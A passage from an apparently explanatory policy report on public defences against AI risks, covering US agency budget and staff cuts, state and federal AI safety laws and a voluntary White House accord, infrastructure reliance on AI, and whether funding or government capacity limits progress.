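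The comparison shows that the industry could afford to pay for much more defence, but the amount needed can't be judged from what the industry spends. Small sums can also achieve a lot where they remove a bottleneck, such as the shortage of software maintainers. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on making their own models safe and what hospitals and governments already spend on security. Even with generous allowances for those, spending aimed at AI risks looks far below the 1% of GDP or more recommended in about two thirds of the runs of Jones's model.

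### Agencies that would handle an emergency

Most public defence against AI misuse will come from agencies whose budgets don't mention AI, and several of the American ones have been shrinking. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, had left the federal cyber defence agency. The cut proposed for its 2027 budget would come on top of those departures.

The agency also ended its funding agreement with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) in September 2025. The centre warns thousands of public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities, about attacks and helps them respond. A year after the federal funding ended, OpenAI chose the centre for a pilot that trains local defenders to use Daybreak.

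Public health has also faced cuts. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would reduce its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000, including about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though it later reinstated some of those dismissed. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, saying it would favour other kinds of vaccine. The projects were worth nearly $500 million, almost four times as much as the resilience grants that Zaremba described. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly for a new virus, which would be valuable against an engineered one.

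These cuts had little to do with AI, and a smaller agency may still do its most important work well. But the people who left would have helped handle an AI-assisted attack or epidemic, and new staff need time to learn the job. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls instead for a stronger civil defence in which business owners, health workers, farmers and heads of household have a role.

### Laws and promises

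Legislators have been more active than budget officials. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits. Reuters reported the White House deadlines on 3 December, and The National Law Review reported the European deadlines in July.

| Measure | When it applies | Main duties |
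|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
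| EU rules for high-risk AI | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Risk management and human oversight for AI in sensitive uses |

The three state laws and the accord govern developers. They may make a dangerous release less likely, and they give outsiders more information, but they don't fund protections such as backup generators for hospitals. The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models have not signed it.

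The penalties are light for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the company takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Bad publicity may deter it more than a fine. The accord's deadlines are also in the wrong order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due.

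Incident reports could help protect the public if someone acts on them. In California, developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, which already deals with fires and earthquakes. If a developer reports that criminals have found a way to use its model against water systems, the office could warn utilities within hours. But it would need staff who understand the report, and because developers have up to 15 days to submit one, the warning might come after the attack.

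The EU's high-risk rules come closest to building defences throughout society, because they also bind organisations that use AI. For example, a company that lets AI control part of a water or electricity supply will have to keep trained people in a position to oversee it. The EU has postponed these rules. The first group was due in August 2026 and now starts 16 months later, while open-weight models take about four months to catch up with the frontier. In the meantime, an EU ban on apps that make fake nude images takes effect on 2 December 2026. The ban addresses a harm that schools already face, but it does not protect infrastructure such as the power grid.

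### Accidents in systems that depend on AI

Money and laws have focused mainly on criminals and AI developers, but two 2026 studies focus more on the organisations that install AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its failures. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

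They point out that electricity companies increasingly use AI to manage the grid, while AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. A power cut could therefore disable the AI that engineers need to restore power. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in. An earlier paper by the group warned about society's reliance on a few cloud computing companies, and several large outages have since shown the problem.

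Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems now, because changing course will cost more once operators have built their work around AI. This is a good argument about timing, since a water company can keep its manual controls and the staff who know how to use them fairly cheaply this year, but rebuilding both after five years of automation would be expensive. The paper also gives some support to the worry that exposure grows behind a defence, as the number of homes may have grown behind Japan's low seawalls. A utility could use subsidised AI to repair its software while handing more of its operations to AI, and end up more vulnerable than before.

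Writing for RAND, Jackson makes a broader case that draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. Adding AI agents makes such systems faster and more complicated. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He expects a steady run of damaging incidents, most of them well short of a national catastrophe.

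Jackson thinks resilience could decide which countries gain most from AI. In an invented example that shows why, Country A gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse, so it keeps 60. Country B starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 15, so it keeps 85. B's total overtakes A's just under seven years after A began. But if A's early start lets it gain 130 a year, it keeps 90 and B never catches up. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest where the benefits of AI level off or spread easily, and weaker if an early lead keeps growing.

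Individuals, companies, infrastructure operators, cities and states can all act on his remedies, much as they acted in civil defence and in preparing for terrorism after 2001. This makes resilience possible even when the national government does little, but each of them can easily leave the expensive parts to someone else.

### Whether money or government is the obstacle

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan blame the slow progress mainly on the federal government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. They trace that weakness to vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades, but give no budget or staffing figures to support this.

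Some events since Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 fit their argument. Export controls on Anthropic's models and the White House Accord each involved a few companies and the executive branch, and both came within five months. A programme to protect thousands of utilities would need Congress, several agencies and every state. In May, the best federal example they could find was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination against cyberattacks.

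The OpenAI Foundation, which has plenty of money and doesn't need a legislature's approval, also started slowly. More than a year after its pledge, it had paid out several hundred million dollars across all its programmes. In March it was still looking for an executive director and for people to head some of the programmes. Choosing good projects and finding people to run them takes time in any organisation, so vetoes and procedures can't explain all of the government's delay.

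Cost also matters more to the organisations that need protection than the explanation suggests. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that infrastructure operators have long lacked "the budget, manpower and time" to improve their defences. To replace an old router, a small-town water company needs money and someone who knows how to install the new one, rather than a better-coordinated federal government.

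Weak government capacity is partly the result of officials' decisions. They ended the MS-ISAC agreement and reduced the health department's staff, and they could choose differently. The pandemic payments showed that the federal government can move fast when it wants to and the task is mainly to send money. It has more trouble with work that needs engineers in thousands of places. A sensible programme would therefore use simple grants and shared services where it can, and start hiring early for the rest.

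OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC could help distinguish between the two explanations. It combines subsidised models with guided training and hands-on help. If the organisers randomly assigned some utilities to receive only the models and others the full package, they could compare how many flaws each group had repaired after six months.
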